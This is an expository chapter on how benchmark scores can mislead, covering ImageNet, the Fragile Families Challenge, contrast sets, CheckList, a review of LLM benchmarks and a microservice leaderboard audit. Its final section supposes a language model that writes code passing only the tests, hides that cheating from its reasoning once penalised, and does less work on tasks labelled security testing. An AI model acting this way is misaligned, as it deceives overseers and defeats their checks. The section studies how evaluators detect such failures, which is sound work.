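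Some conditions depend on what the benchmark's designers meant by the task. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. To allow for this, the contest accepted an answer if the right label was among a program's five guesses. A program that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would be marked correct. This is one reason Freiesleben and Zezulka limit the claim about ImageNet to the order of the models rather than their error rates.

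Their other worked example is a contest that nobody really won. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 asked competitors to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. The contest scored predictions $\hat y_i$ of outcomes $y_i$ by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

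where $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect method scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores about 0. The best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for whether a family had suffered material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades and 0.03 for whether a caregiver had lost a job. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than with the average, since $\sqrt{1-0.19} = 0.9$.

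We could conclude from the scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the submissions came close to the best possible predictions and the survey recorded everything relevant. The number and variety of submissions support the first condition, but the dataset had 12,942 features for 4,242 families, a small sample for learning complicated patterns. Other researchers have since reached a score of 0.53 when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties, so some life outcomes are clearly more predictable than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of individual lives will probably be poor, particularly for young and disadvantaged people.

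The claim also determines which weaknesses matter. When researchers resampled the test data for school grades, a different model came first more than half the time. That instability would ruin a claim about which method was best, but it hardly affects a claim that all of them did badly.

### Three ways to study failures

The scores could not show why the predictions of school grades were so poor. To find out, Ian Lundberg and colleagues carried out an error audit, which examines individual failures to find their causes. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the team interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted, and the interviews pointed to a strong network of support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered. In other cases the survey had included the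 right question but recorded the answer wrongly or too coarsely. Events after the survey had also changed some teenagers' lives.

Researchers could address some of these causes by adding a question about support outside the family or recording answers in more detail, but no survey can record an event that hasn't happened yet. An audit like this is good at suggesting causes but weaker at establishing them, because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any surprising result. Auditors therefore need to examine accurate predictions as well as errors. If children whose outcomes were predicted accurately had equally strong support outside their families, that support would not explain the errors.

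Contrast sets test a suspected weakness more directly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items that changed the right answer. In one negative film review, the director's efforts add up to "so very little" and the film fails to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the efforts "come to fruition" and the film "creates a deep connection", but most other words stay the same. A model that relies on incidental features will tend to give both versions the same label.

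On 488 film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the ordinary test to 84.2% on the edited versions. People scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edits had not made the task much harder. BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs and made at least one mistake in the other 22.2%. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%. If the ordinary score also holds for the original versions of the reviews that the experts edited, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, so in nearly every failed pair it must have given the same label to two reviews with opposite meanings.

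Model scores fell on all ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues tried, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. They also tested people on four of the datasets. On one reading-comprehension dataset, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions may explain part of the model's drop. The experts made their edits without looking at the model's answers, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's mistakes. For most datasets, the editing took one to three minutes per item, or about a week's work for 1,000 items.

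A contrast set can reveal that a model relies on the wrong features, but passing the set does not prove that the model uses the right ones, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

Behavioural tests cover more kinds of failure with less manual work. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea from software engineers, who test a program's functions one at a time. Their tool, CheckList, helps people write three kinds of test for language models. The first kind uses simple items with an obvious answer. The second changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. The third changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. The last two kinds don't need labelled data, because they only compare a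 model's answers before and after the change.

One of the systems they tested was Google Cloud's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They used a template to write sentences like "I didn't love the food", and the service got 76.4% of them wrong. When they swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, its judgement changed in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

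These percentages don't estimate how often the service would fail its customers, because a template doesn't produce sentences in the proportions that customers write them. For that estimate, a company would have to find out how often negated sentences occur in its own texts. But a developer can use the percentages to decide where to look for faults, which isn't possible with only an overall accuracy of, say, 90%. In an experiment, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as those without it.

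### How often do benchmark papers do this?

Gardner's and Ribeiro's teams tested models that are long out of date, but the problem of items that are too alike remains. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that benchmarks for large language models include reworded versions of their questions, because small changes in wording can affect these models' answers. It also recommends analyzing common failures to check whether they come from a weakness in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure or from something else, such as trouble with the answer format.

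The recommendations come from a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts read the papers and recorded what each one reported:

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Reused items from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
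| Compared the results with another benchmark of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted ($0.782 \times 0.522 \approx 0.41$).

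Reusing existing questions can also narrow a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, some of which are widely used. Still, disagreements between reviewers are far too small to explain the gap between 16% and good practice.

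The review applies its own checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. It credits the benchmark with a clear definition and newly written questions, but its developers had not analysed the models' errors. Other researchers later sorted these errors into types and used the results to improve new models. The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning needs to provide more evidence.

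### An audit of fault-diagnosis leaderboards

A large website often consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When the site breaks, engineers can use a diagnosis method that ranks the likely causes from measurements such as memory use and response times. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited the leaderboards for these methods in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*. They reran 16 methods on three public benchmarks, which together cover 11 systems and 778 faults. Ten of the methods came from published research, and the others were simple rules and baselines.

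These benchmarks rank methods by their average score over several systems, but an engineer has only one system to repair. Hu and colleagues therefore computed the lead $\Delta_s$ of one method over another on each system $s$. They then compared the average lead (the margin) with the standard deviation of the leads across systems (the spread). Here are two examples with similar margins, in percentage points. BARO, CIRCA and RCD are published methods.

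| Comparison | Lead on each system | Margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA, on RCAEval | 6.4, 14.4, 23.2 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| RCD over BARO, on PetShop | −15.4, 19.2, 37.5, 12.5 | 13.5 | 21.9 |

BARO beats CIRCA on all three applications, so an engineer responsible for any of them can reasonably follow the ranking. RCD leads BARO, but under heavy traffic RCD diagnosed none of the 26 faults correctly. Among 23 comparisons between published methods, the margin was larger than the spread in 15, and 14 of those leads held on every system. Six of the other eight leads reversed on at least one system.

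Part of this pattern is simple arithmetic. With $k$ systems, margin $\bar\Delta$ and spread $\sigma$, no lead can be lower than

$$\bar\Delta - \frac{k-1}{\sqrt k}\,\sigma.$$

With three systems, a reversal is therefore impossible once the margin exceeds about 1.15 times the spread, and with four, once it exceeds 1.5 times. Small samples also inflate the spread. Two of the PetShop scenarios have only eight faults each, so RCD's 37.5-point lead in one of them is a difference of three faults.

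The spread is a good summary of the systems already tested, but it does not predict results on a new one. Hu and colleagues left out each system in turn and ranked the methods on the rest. In 8 of 36 choices between neighbouring methods, the higher-ranked method did worse on the omitted system. They then calculated the margin and spread without that system, as an engineer with a new website would have to. Four of the wrong choices were among the 19 with a margin larger than the spread, and four were among the other 17, so comparing the margin with the spread was not a useful way to spot the wrong choices.

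The audit also found that scores could depend on details of the evaluation program. For two of its applications, RCAEval supplies two tables of measurements for each fault, a raw one with hundreds of columns and a shorter one. The documentation describes the short table, but the program reads the raw one. On an application called Sock Shop, CIRCA beat RCD by 31.5 points with the short tables, but RCD beat CIRCA by 9.6 points with the raw tables for the same faults. Both differences were statistically significant.

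Other mistakes produced no error message. One method relied on a function that a newer version of a software library had removed. Without it, the method returned the columns of the input table in their original order, and this list was scored as a diagnosis. On another application, 50 of the 125 tables contained the same column heading twice, which made CIRCA fail in the same way. Removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's accuracy on those 50 faults from 22% to 82% and eliminated another method's 18-point lead over it. Checking whether a method's ranking matched the order of the columns exposed both problems.

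Looking at individual failures also explained one of the largest drops in the audit. BARO's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 14.4% on a newer collection of faults from the Online Boutique application. The true cause was still among its top three candidates in 87.8% of cases, so BARO could still find faults. But the new data included measurements of disk activity, and in 77 of 90 cases BARO ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the real fault was. An engineer who knew this might exclude those measurements or check the top three candidates rather than discard the method.

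Hu and colleagues nearly made one of these mistakes. Their first runs used the raw tables, and they noticed only because BARO's score didn't match the published one. They recommend reporting, next to each average lead, its margin of error, the number of systems won and lost, the worst result, the input table used, and how many runs failed. They also want benchmark papers to publish the result for every case, so that others can recompute the comparisons. None of the 21 papers whose released files they could check had done this for all the methods and data in its main comparison.

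### When a score hides a failure

A score can also improve because a failure has become harder to see. Suppose a language model sometimes cheats on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that works only on the tests, and its developer wants to stop this. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It cheats in 20 of 100 tasks, and its reasoning mentions the cheating each time. The developer adds a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating, and after more training the number of tasks with such reasoning falls from 20 to 5. But when the developer inspects the code, 20 of the 100 programs still cheat.

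The inspection reveals the problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own work. That independence is also a good reason to be careful about training a model on the evidence evaluators use to catch its failures.

Matched tasks can expose another kind of hidden failure. Suppose a model completes 40% of a large set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as security testing, but 60% when the instructions describe the same tasks as routine maintenance.

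On its own, the score of 40% would suggest that the other tasks were too hard for the model. The matched version shows that the model can do considerably better, and that the description of the work affects how much of it the model does. This comparison works like an ablation, except that the evaluator changes part of the task instead of part of the model.

The comparison does not establish why the description matters. Evaluators could investigate by varying the instructions further, for instance by keeping the label "security testing" but removing every mention of attackers. If the gap then disappeared, the label alone could not explain it.
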